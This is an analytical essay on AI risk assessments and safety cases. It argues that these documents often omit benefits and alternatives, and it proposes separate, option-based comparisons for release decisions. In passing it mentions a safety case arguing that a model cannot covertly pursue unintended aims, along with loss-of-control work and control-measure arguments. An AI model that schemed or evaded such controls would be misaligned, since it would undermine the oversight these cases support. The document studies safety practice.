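# Weighing Benefits and Alternatives in AI Risk Assessments and Safety Cases

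## What risk assessments and safety cases are for

Risk assessments and safety cases are documents that inform decisions about whether and how to use a hazardous technology. A risk assessment identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm is. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers wrote such documents for nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms for decades before AI developers did. In AI, the companies that build the systems write most of them. The decisions they inform range from whether to train a model to whether to release it for public download.

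### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A language model's ability to write convincing letters in a bank's name is a hazard, because a fraudster could use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) both define risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The same hazard can therefore carry very different risks. The letter-writing model is a larger risk on a public website than in one bank's correspondence department.

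Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the probability of harm, its severity, or both. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned information relevant to chemical and biological weapons from its training data. The data is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, finds that some still get through, and adds further guardrails. The risk that remains is the residual risk. A person known as the risk owner must then accept it or put more resources into reducing it.

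An acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries have a middle region like the one between these two limits, where the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, the operator keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth.

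Criteria for AI are much looser. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out outside factors that affect how large the risk is, such as who the likely attackers are. Many developers also refer to marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with a stated baseline.

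### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a top-level claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free online account can use. A simplified version follows.

- Claim: in this deployment, the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
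- Argument: the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Experts have drawn red lines, meaning levels of dangerous ability, and the system crosses none of them.
- Evidence: a record of how the experts chose the red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its abilities.

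The claim holds only within a limited scope. In the sketch, users reach the model through an online service, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The developer also allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and has to write a new case once the model's gains exceed that allowance. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be enough for a real system.

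Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. They check whether the smaller claims together imply the top one, and whether the evidence supports each smaller claim. It is easy to neglect the argument that links the evidence to the top claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example that puts the evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. Readers learn that the model failed some tests, but not why those failures should reassure them.

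Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that can fill that middle layer into four groups. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. All four address whether the harm will happen, so a developer could complete any of them without discussing the system's benefits.

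### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Companies in industries such as energy and transport once demonstrated that a system was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think comprehensively about the safety of their systems. The safety case made companies responsible for that thinking. Feakins and colleagues date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars. In some industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

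Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long complained that they give false assurance. After the loss of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod MR2, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues propose a different version, in which outside experts would write a risk case and regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence has already reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Both documents in Clymer and colleagues' proposal would address only danger, so neither the developer nor the outside experts would have to say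 what the public loses if the system is not deployed.

Work on safety cases for frontier AI began mainly in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their framework in March. In August, the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then, with a focus on loss of control. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into the policies that govern their most capable models.

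In older industries, engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they decommission the system. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly come after a finished model has passed its tests. By then, developers can no longer choose whether or how to train the model.

### Who writes, who reads, who decides

The developer normally writes the safety case because it has the best access to the system and usually the most expertise. Buhl and colleagues describe an internal route in which one team writes the case, a second team reviews it and senior management decides. In an external route, an auditor may review the case, or a regulator may both review it and decide. Governments, users of the model and companies that build products on it may also read the case, for reassurance or to learn which uses it does not cover.

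The outside check is weak for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for validating developers' pre-release decisions to accept a risk. In practice, a company can write the acceptance criterion, assess its own model against it, and decide that the model passes.

These documents can feed at least five decisions:

1. whether to start or continue training a model;
2. whether to use it inside the company;
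3. whether to release it to a limited group;
4. whether to open it to everyone through an online service;
5. whether to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run and modify a copy.

Of the decisions these documents inform, releasing a model's weights is the hardest to reverse because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a developer can withdraw a dangerous system only while it still controls the weights. Internal deployment gets the least scrutiny. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, far less is known about how they make that decision than about external releases.

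Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a safety case informed any decision. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six external reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They could not establish whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as exploratory research. They recommend that reviewers ask for an explicit statement of a safety case's purpose and the decisions it is meant to support.

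### Two different questions

It is easy to confuse whether a system is safe enough with whether deploying it is better than the alternatives. We can answer the first question by judging one system against one criterion, but the second requires comparing several courses of action, each with its own harms and benefits.

In medicine, a treatment can fail a safety criterion and still be the right choice. Suppose a disease kills 80 of every 100 patients within a year if doctors do nothing. With a new drug, 20 still die of the disease and 5 die of liver failure caused by the drug. No sensible criterion for ordinary medicines, such as headache tablets, would allow this drug, but it cuts deaths among these patients from 80 to 25. Now suppose a second drug appears that works equally well and kills only 1 patient in 100. The first drug's hazards and residual risk are unchanged, but prescribing it is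 now the wrong choice for most patients. A sugar pill would satisfy almost any safety criterion, but giving it to these patients instead of either drug would also be wrong, because 80 of every 100 would still die within a year.

AI decisions have the same structure, though the numbers are far less certain. A model that is very good at finding software flaws, for example, could help criminals break into systems or help maintainers repair them first. The developer might release it to everyone, give it only to maintainers for some months, or withhold it. The hazards are much the same for each option, but the risks and benefits differ. Withholding the model could also leave maintainers without help that attackers can get elsewhere. An argument from inability works poorly for such a model because the ability that makes it dangerous also makes it useful. Buhl and colleagues list the treatment of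 defensive uses among the unsolved problems for AI safety cases.

Risk management already addresses both whether a risk is acceptable and whether to release a system. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish criteria for accepting a risk from criteria for choosing between options such as deployment, delay, restriction or further safeguards. They discuss weighing harms against benefits as part of choosing between options. In the process they describe, the deployment decision comes after the risk has been judged acceptable. A system whose risk is unacceptable is therefore not released, however useful it may be, and somebody still has to decide whether releasing a system that passes is wise.

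The drug example shows where this order is hard to keep to. If people would accept a 5 per cent chance of death from a cancer drug but not from a headache tablet, the acceptance criterion already depends on a view about benefits and about what else the patient could take, though nobody may have written that view down.

The general standards also differ on whether risk includes possible gains. ISO 31000, which covers every kind of organisational risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and this includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the Guide 51 definition for frontier AI, because protecting human life and physical integrity comes first there. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) moves slightly towards the broader view.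 It lists questions for people who must make a decision based on a safety case. Most of them test whether the decision-maker has understood the case and its limits, but one is about what would be lost by declining or delaying.

A conventional safety case leaves out the benefits lost if an AI system isn't deployed. The people who write it could reasonably say that they were asked only about safety, and that someone else can compare the options. But no one else may do so, or they may lack the information they need. Should a risk assessment or safety case address only safety, or should it also help decision-makers compare the options?

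## What readers conclude when they see only the risks

A risk assessment with no false statements can still mislead if readers draw conclusions about things it does not discuss, such as how useful the system is. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested whether people draw such conclusions. Their best-known experiments concern power stations, medicines and imaginary purchases. None of these experiments used a safety case or other document about an AI system, so they apply to AI decisions only by analogy.

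### How risk information changes judgments of benefit

Societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, so among the activities that remain, risk and benefit should if anything rise together. Yet people usually rate something as less useful the riskier they think it is. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested whether one judgment causes the other. A little over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts argued that the risk was high, the risk was low, the benefit was high or the benefit was low. The researchers told the students in the instructions that the texts would leave out the other side.

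The low-risk text on nuclear power described federal inspectors at every plant and an accident rate similar to that of other ways of producing electricity. It gave no reason to think nuclear power was more useful. After students read it, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but their average benefit rating also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

This tendency had many exceptions. Only half of the 657 readings moved the judgment the text addressed in the intended direction. In those cases, the student's other judgment moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, in the opposite direction 23 per cent of the time, and otherwise did not change.

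Finucane and colleagues attribute the pattern to an "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people judge both risk and benefit from their general good or bad feeling about a thing. If so, people should rely on the shortcut more when they are rushed. In a separate experiment with 54 Australian students, those who had about five seconds per rating linked high risk with low benefit more strongly (an average correlation of −0.45, against −0.33 without a time limit), but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

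The main result held up when Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three technologies with 1,552 American and British adults (*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, 2022). Texts about high risk lowered ratings of benefit by about 1 point out of 10, and texts about low risk raised them by about 0.7. Texts about high benefit lowered ratings of risk by about 0.6, but people who read that a technology was not very useful did not come to think it more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment shows that feelings cause these effects. Participants may have taken "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

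A safety case argues that the risk is low, so the closest match among these texts is the reassuring one. People who read that text thought more highly of the technology's benefits afterward. If readers of AI documents respond as these participants did, a safety case that never mentions benefits could lead them to overestimate how useful the system is, while a list of hazards would lower their estimate.

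The experiments do not show that a two-sided text would correct this. Efendic and colleagues gave 192 British participants information on both risk and benefit, the comparison that matters most here, but left that group out of the analysis because they could not use it to test the inverse relationship they were studying.

### Judging one option at a time

Readers can also go wrong because they have nothing to compare a system with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one of them offered more for the intact one. (Taken alone, the difference between the groups who saw one dictionary was weak, but the reversal as a whole was clear.)

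Hsee argues that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. People who see an option on its own judge it mainly by the features that are easy to judge. The same pattern appeared when 112 students set salaries for two imaginary programmers. Students who saw both candidates offered more to the one who had written 70 programs in the relevant language, but when students saw only one candidate, the one with 10 programs and much higher university grades got higher offers. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies in which preferences changed in this way.

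A small addition to the description can remove the problem. In Hsee's last experiment, 202 students priced CD players that differed in disc capacity and in a technical measure of sound distortion. The usual reversal appeared, except among students who also read that distortion on most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. The range let them tell a good figure from a bad one without seeing a second player.

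Safety cases usually describe one system. Readers can easily grasp whether it has crossed a red line, but it is much harder for them to judge whether 40 per cent on a test of hacking ability is high, or whether saving software maintainers a thousand hours is a large benefit. Hsee's results suggest that readers will give such figures too little weight until they see a range of values or a competing system's figures. The results also suggest how comparisons could be abused. Hsee points out that the direction of the reversal is predictable, so a seller can decide whether to present a product alone or beside others depending on where it is strong. A developer choosing which other models to show beside its own would have the same opportunity.

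### Forgetting the alternatives

The opportunity cost of a choice is the benefit of the option given up. In 2009 Shane Frederick and colleagues published experiments suggesting that people often overlook it. They asked participants whether they would buy a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was described only as not buying it, 75 per cent said they would buy. When the description also mentioned keeping the money for other purchases, 55 per cent did, although everyone presumably already knew they could do that. In another experiment, a similar reminder cut the share from 73 to 37 per cent.

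Later researchers found much smaller effects. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, pooled 39 experiments with about 12,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the 2009 experiments. A reminder would therefore turn an even split between buying and not buying into roughly 40 to 60, or 43 to 57 on the lower estimate. More than half of the experiments concerned consumer goods, and nearly all the choices were hypothetical.

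Public decisions are closer to the case of AI. In *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, Persson and Tinghög (2020) asked 957 people, a mix of members of the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priorities, to act as policymakers. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to fund a health programme when reminded that the money could pay for other programmes. The wider evidence on policy is mixed. Of the three sets of policy experiments Maguire and colleagues included, one showed no effect, one a moderate effect and one quite a large effect.

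In these experiments, overlooking the alternative usually made people too ready to accept the option in front of them. When a developer submits a safety case for general release, reviewers may approve the release because it meets the criterion, without asking whether a limited release would have been better. If the proposal is to withhold a model, they are likely to overlook how people would have used it.

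### Documents that show both sides

Medicine has the most experience with documents that try to show benefits alongside risks. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch at Dartmouth designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives a medicine's benefits and side effects in numbers, and published two randomised trials of it in 2009. In one, 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. The other used two drugs that prevent heart disease. According to Dartmouth Medicine, the medical school's magazine, the comparison group saw the standard advertisement with the "brief summary", the page of drug information that normally accompanies it.

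Sixty-eight per cent of the people with the boxes said they would take the better drug for bothersome heartburn, a larger share than in the comparison group. In the heart-disease trial, people with the boxes knew more about how much the drugs help.

These trials show that ordinary readers can use a short table of benefits and harms. They are weaker evidence about documents that list only hazards, because the comparison group also saw an advertisement promoting the drug. In addition, the box replaced prose with a table, and KFF Health News' *Study Researches Ways of Getting Drug Information to Consumers* notes that the box compared each drug with a placebo and older treatments and listed alternatives. Any of these changes could account for most of the effect.

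Patient decision aids, which may be leaflets, videos or websites, go further because they start from the patient's choice and set out the options. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, cite a review of 105 randomised trials in which patients who used these aids knew more, had more realistic expectations and felt less conflicted than patients who received usual care. They also report that fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations for slipped discs when they knew about non-surgical options. So information about alternatives can change serious decisions, although a fall in operations doesn't by itself prove that the patients chose better.

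The IPDAS standards require balance, which Martin, Brogård Andersen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 64 articles to define in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*. They define it as an "objective, complete, salient, transparent, evidence-informed, and unbiased presentation" of the condition and all relevant options, including each option's features, benefits, harms and procedures. The presentation must not favour one option over another, and it must let people focus on what is important and take it in. Even an accurate conventional safety case would not meet this definition, because it covers only one option and only that option's harms.

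Balance has proved harder to measure than to define. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar and colleagues, 2013) found that only 10 of 40 articles had assessed balance, all by asking users. Between 70 and 96 per cent of users called side-by-side displays balanced. That is encouraging, but people may not notice that a display has given them a slanted impression. By 2021 many more researchers had measured balance, but only 8 of the 64 articles examined how bias might enter. Martin and colleagues recommend experiments to find out.

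### Would expert reviewers do the same?

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects among reviewers of safety cases. Most of the participants in these studies were students or members of the public who read a paragraph or a page and answered at once, with nothing at stake. A reviewer may spend days on a safety case and argue about it with colleagues. Reviewers also normally know that the document covers only safety, and some have separate information about the system's uses.

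However, knowing that a text is partial may not be enough to correct for it. The Oregon students had been told that theirs was partial, but their judgments of the missing side still shifted. Expertise should help most when it supplies the missing comparison, as when an audio engineer already knows what a good distortion figure is. Reviewers of a new AI model often lack that knowledge, especially about benefits, because nobody has used the model yet.

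Health care provides some direct evidence on how experts decide. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, used a matching task to find pairs of treatment options that a participant considered equally good, one with a lower health risk and the other with a lower cost. When participants later had to choose within such pairs, the public picked the lower health risk in 92 per cent of choices and experts did so in 84 per cent. Using safety to break a tie is not unreasonable, so the percentages alone don't prove an error. But health risk decided most choices even though participants could also see the costs. Tinghög similarly observes in *The psychology of opportunity costs* that in real decisions involving patient safety, decision-makers rarely think openly about other uses of the money. Adding a section on benefits to a safety case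 might therefore change readers' beliefs without much changing their decisions.

### An experiment on readers of safety cases

A direct test would recruit people who review such documents for a living: safety staff at AI companies, government evaluators, auditors and officials. They could all read a safety case for the same invented model, one that is very good at finding software flaws. Researchers would assign each reader at random to one of four versions:

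- the safety case alone;
- the safety case with a notice that nobody has assessed benefits or alternatives;
- the safety case with a section on benefits;
- the safety case with a table comparing general release, early access for software maintainers, and withholding the model.

Extra technical detail would make the shorter versions as long as the others. Readers would estimate quantities, such as how many serious flaws maintainers would repair within six months and how many break-ins criminals would commit with the model's help. Quantities are better than ratings because readers giving ratings are more likely to use "risky" to mean "bad". Readers would then choose among the three courses of action or ask for more information before choosing.

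The researchers would also need to vary the level of risk. They should do this by changing how well the company detects misuse by criminals, while keeping the model's abilities fixed. If they made the model better at finding flaws, readers could reasonably infer that it was both more dangerous and more useful. With its abilities fixed, readers' estimates of what maintainers would repair should stay the same as the risk changes. If people who had only the safety case gave lower estimates when the risk was higher, they would be inferring a smaller benefit from the greater risk, as the Oregon students did. The version with the notice would show whether a one-line warning is enough to prevent this.

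Finding enough experts would be difficult. A comparison of two groups needs about 325 readers in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one for opportunity costs. There may not be that many experienced reviewers of AI safety cases willing to take part. Each reviewer could instead judge several invented systems, reading a different version of the document for each. Someone who has just read a full comparison will probably notice what the next document lacks, so the researchers should randomise the order and analyse each reviewer's first judgement separately.

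## Deciding whether benefits belong in the document

Leaving benefits out of a safety case does little damage if decision-makers get that information elsewhere and know they need it. Whether benefits belong in the document therefore depends on how decision-makers use it. The three main arrangements are a fixed limit, separate documents on risks and benefits, and a single comparison of the options.

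### Three arrangements

Under a fixed limit, the assessor writes only about hazards, and the system passes if its risk is low enough. Whoever set the limit has already weighed the benefits, at least roughly. Engineers work this way when they design protective equipment. An engineer designing an emergency shut-off valve, for example, has to keep its failure rate within a limit but does not have to argue that the plant is worth building. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the standard scheme, in which equipment at the lowest level may fail up to one time in ten when it has to act, and equipment at the highest level no more than one time in 10,000.

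This arrangement suits technologies whose benefits and alternatives vary little from one system to the next, as long as assessors can measure the risk and the public accepts whoever set the limit. Airliners nearly meet these conditions, but frontier AI models do not, because their uses vary widely and developers mostly choose their own limits. Buhl and colleagues accept that a developer may set the objective of its own safety case, but ask reviewers to assess that choice too. A reviewer can hardly judge whether one in ten million is the right figure without knowing roughly what people gain by taking the risk.

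With separate documents, one team assesses the risks, another assesses the benefits, and the decision-maker reads both. The consultancy Risktec describes how risk criteria convert a figure such as one in ten million a year into a judgement such as "negligible risk", which the decision-maker can weigh against one such as "high economic benefit". Each team can work without pressure from the other, and each document can have its own expert reviewers. But the decision-maker can combine the documents only if they cover the same options, people and period. Labels make this harder because they can leave out how many people are exposed. A yearly risk of death of one in ten million may be negligible for one user, but across a billion users it means about 100 deaths a year.

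In a single comparison, the assessor sets out several options, including doing nothing, and estimates the harms and benefits of each. Environmental impact statements in the United States take this form. It suits decisions where the options differ a lot and there is no agreed limit on risk, as seems true of most frontier model releases. It also takes the most work and gives the assessor the most opportunities to slant the result.

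### Reading a safety result as a release decision

Consider again a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Suppose its developer will accept no more than 20 serious break-ins a year in which criminals use the model, and its analysts produce these (invented) estimates:

| Option | Break-ins the model enables | Break-ins that repairs prevent | Net effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 15 | 40 | 25 fewer |
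| Early access for maintainers | 3 | 35 | 32 fewer |
| Withholding the model | 0 | 0 | no change |

A document that covers only hazards would correctly show that general release meets the limit. If readers took this as a reason to go ahead, there would be seven more break-ins a year than under early access.

Suppose better evidence raises the first figure from 15 to 25. The document would correctly conclude that general release fails. Readers who withheld the model for this reason would again overlook early access. Their decision would also lead to more break-ins than general release, which would still prevent 15 more than it caused.

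The risk assessment contains no error in either case, so checking it more carefully would not help. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as inputs to "go/no go" decisions. That format leaves out early access, which makes the mistake easy.

### Arguments for comparing the options

Mary O'Brien, a botanist and environmental campaigner, argued in *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000) that "no risk is acceptable if there are better alternatives". She reasoned that nobody can show a hazardous activity to be safe, because nobody can examine all its consequences, and that a society cannot avoid every hazardous activity. It can choose the least harmful way to get the benefit it wants, but only if it compares the alternatives.

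Peter Montague gave an example in *Making Good Decisions* (Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly, 1995), which credits O'Brien with the main ideas. Officials decide to burn a community's waste and then call in a risk assessor, who finds that the incinerator will harm only one in a million people living nearby. Even if the assessor is right, nobody has asked whether the community could recycle more, or separate out the toxic materials and bury the rest.

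In a 2001 talk, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Beyond Democratization Of Risk Assessment*, O'Brien explained how she came to distrust fixed limits. In the 1980s, the herbicide dacthal turned up in wells in eastern Oregon at up to 431 micrograms per litre, not far below a draft federal guideline of 500. A year later, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a new guideline of 3,500. The agency relied on the same 1963 study of rats, but it now assumed that an adult rather than a child was drinking the water, and it cut the safety factor from 1,000 to 100. O'Brien concluded that most assessors were looking for an amount they could call acceptable instead of thinking about the harm that might occur.

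Her positive example concerns herbicides in the forests of Oregon and Washington. Campaigners had won five court rulings against the government's environmental impact statements, and the courts had stopped all the Forest Service's herbicide spraying in the two states. When the agency asked O'Brien's organisation how to avoid another lawsuit, the campaigners told it to stop using pesticide advocates as risk analysts and to develop a credible option that used as little herbicide as possible. The Forest Service eventually chose something very similar. This is a single case, told by a participant, and the courts had put the agency under heavy pressure. But somebody had to work out the option in detail before anyone could choose it, and an analyst estimating a safe dose would have had no reason to do that.

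Branden Johnson, a scientist at New Jersey's environmental agency, reviewed *Making Better Environmental Decisions* in 2001. He agreed that considering more than one option would improve decisions on balance, but thought O'Brien expected too much of it. He pointed out that the effects of the alternatives are uncertain too, that a comparison has more variables to manipulate and more participants, and that waiting for it may delay protective measures. He also rejected the idea that risk assessment can handle only one option at a time, since assessors can estimate the risk of each alternative. A weaker version of O'Brien's argument still holds. Comparing options will often not produce an obvious answer, but without a comparison people can overlook a better option.

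John Graham and Jonathan Wiener also argued for comparison in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), although O'Brien's talk treats Graham as an opponent. They worried that a measure against one risk, the "target risk", often creates or increases another, the "countervailing risk". The new risk may be of the same or a different kind, and it may fall on the same people or on others. In an example from Johnson's review, disinfecting drinking water leaves by-products that carry their own risks, but a regulator who cut back on disinfection could cause an epidemic.

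This argument requires only that caution can have harmful side effects. That is hard to deny for AI, since withholding the flaw-finding model would leave some flaws unrepaired for longer. Opponents of any safety measure can think of a side effect, but precautions can also have unexpected benefits, so a fair comparison has to include both kinds of effect, with evidence for each. Graham and Wiener's approach lets people writing safety documents compare the harms of releasing a model with the harms of withholding it, without putting a value on money or convenience.

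Participants in online discussions of AI safety also argue that, in practice, companies deciding whether to release a very capable system are unlikely to have a safety case reliable enough to justify release by itself, because its reasoning may be wrong. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe below one in ten million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true probability is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then adds a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit in the safety case.

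A company that releases the system anyway must think the risk is worth taking, perhaps because it expects the model to help with safety research or believes a less careful competitor is close behind. Outsiders cannot check such beliefs if the company never writes them down. Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations are one attempt to record them. A defender of fixed limits could say the company should not release the system at all, and for a large enough catastrophe this may be right, but the company's actual reasons would be no easier to examine.

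### What the National Research Council recommended in 1983 and 2009

US regulators of chemicals faced a similar question decades earlier. After bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin and asbestos, Congress asked for a study of whether the government should separate the assessment of risks from policy decisions. This led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The Red Book defined risk assessment as using the available facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard, and risk management as weighing policy options and choosing one in light of engineering, economic, social and political concerns. Under this division, weighing benefits and alternatives is part of risk management.

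The committee did not want to isolate the two activities from each other. It advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation because assessors would then be less responsive to regulators' needs. It also found no clear evidence that any one structure worked best. D. Warner North, a committee member, recalled in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee had also recommended that agencies publish written assessments before making regulatory decisions and that outside scientists review the assessments.

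*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 report for the EPA by another National Research Council committee, proposed changing the order of the work. Under the Red Book's model, the options that officials considered depended on what the assessors found. The 2009 committee wanted officials to identify the options first. Assessors would then estimate the risk if the agency took no action and the risk that would remain after each possible action, treating uncertainty the same way throughout so that readers could compare the results. The scientific steps would stay the same. Knowing the options would also help assessors decide how much detail they needed, which mattered at an agency where many assessments took 10 to 20 years.

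In a later chapter, *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the committee proposed a team of senior officials to state the problem, draw up preliminary options and make sure assessors considered trade-offs between risks. It also wanted analyses of costs and benefits to get the same kind of peer review as risk assessments.

The 2009 approach is closest to having separate documents, except that every analyst works from the same list of options. It only partly applies to AI. When the EPA considers cleaning up a pollutant, much of the benefit is a reduction in risk, so a risk assessment of each option already covers it. An AI model's benefits might include faster medical research or cheaper legal advice, and comparing risks alone would not reveal them.

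### Arguments for keeping benefits out

One objection to including benefits is that a safety claim should not depend on profit. The probability that a model helps someone make a weapon is the same whether the model earns a million dollars or a billion, so an assessor whose estimate falls as expected revenue rises has made a mistake. This is a good argument for keeping benefits out of risk estimates, but a weaker one for ignoring them when deciding which risks to accept, because any limit already reflects a view of which risks are worth taking. For example, we accept more serious side effects from cancer drugs than from headache tablets. Authors should therefore never use a system's benefits to support a claim that harm is unlikely, and they should distinguish the company's revenue from benefits to the people who bear the risk.

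Asking assessors to describe a product's benefits may also compromise their independence. They may start to want the product released, and managers may press them for a lower risk figure so that the benefits appear to outweigh the risks. The Red Book expressed great concern about such interference. The 2009 committee thought that agencies could discuss options early without inviting interference if they took appropriate precautions. But the committee was considering public agencies, whose decisions people can challenge in court. At an AI company, the executives who want to release a model may also control the safety team's budget.

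The best protection is probably to have the safety team finish its risk estimates before it sees any benefit estimates. The team would know which options to assess, but not what the rest of the company expected to gain from each. This requires separate authors and a fixed order of work, but the decision-maker can still see a full comparison.

Benefits are also easy to assert. A developer can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but before release it may have little more than a forecast of how much the model will speed up research, and it has a reason to overstate that forecast. Readers may then give up a well-supported safeguard for a benefit that never arrives. But leaving the forecast out would not stop executives from believing it, and would keep outside reviewers from challenging it. It is better to include the forecast and hold it to the same standard of evidence as the developer's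 claims about risk.

A deeper objection is that some harms should not be traded for benefits at all. If general release enables 25 break-ins and prevents 40, there are fewer victims overall, but many of the 25 would otherwise have been safe, and nobody asked for their consent. The distribution of harm also matters. Khlaaf and Myers West discuss Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who described a way of valuing harm in which one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. A table that adds up days of disability would treat them as equal. Johnson adds that politicians and citizens resist making any but the most banal trade-offs explicit, so requiring them in a document may produce evasive answers.

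Refusing to trade harms against benefits does not prevent harm when every option involves some. People who suffer break-ins because a developer withheld the model did not consent to that harm either. There may still be good reasons to treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, especially when the harm is mass death. A decision-maker can act on those reasons by discarding any option that exceeds a firm limit on such harms and comparing the rest.

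### The AI Now Institute's criticism

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with vague substitutes that lower the standard. For example, they object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target for how robust its safeguards must be. In traditional engineering, somebody else sets the target and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Their main concern is military AI.

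Khlaaf and Myers West also object to AI developers, who have a stake in the outcome, deciding which risks are acceptable. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and leave that decision to others. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit equal to the risks people normally accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over the decision and justify lower standards by the supposed benefit of staying ahead of China. They consider that benefit unsubstantiated and think rushing unreliable systems into military use could weaken the United States.

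However, they also write that deciding how safe is safe enough requires "a societally accepted risk-benefit trade-off", so their argument allows for weighing benefits if a public process does it rather than developers. But they say agreeing on such limits can take years or decades, and companies will release many models in the meantime. A developer that says nothing about benefits during those years is still deciding which risks the public will bear. Even so, the criticism is a good reason to treat a developer's comparison of options as a submission from an interested party, and not to present its conclusion as a finding about safety.

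### An arrangement for AI releases

On balance, these arguments favour separate documents that use the same list of options. The safety case would cover only safety and state prominently that it does not recommend release. Different authors would write a second document comparing the options, using the safety case's risk figures unchanged. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* describes a similar division for chemicals, in which comparing alternatives does not replace evaluating risk because it addresses a different question.

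This arrangement works only if the decision-maker receives both documents. If a company is likely to circulate or publish only the safety case, it would be better to include the comparison in it, even if that makes the assessors somewhat less independent. For a minor update to a model already in use, a fixed limit may be enough, as long as someone has recently checked that the alternatives have not changed.

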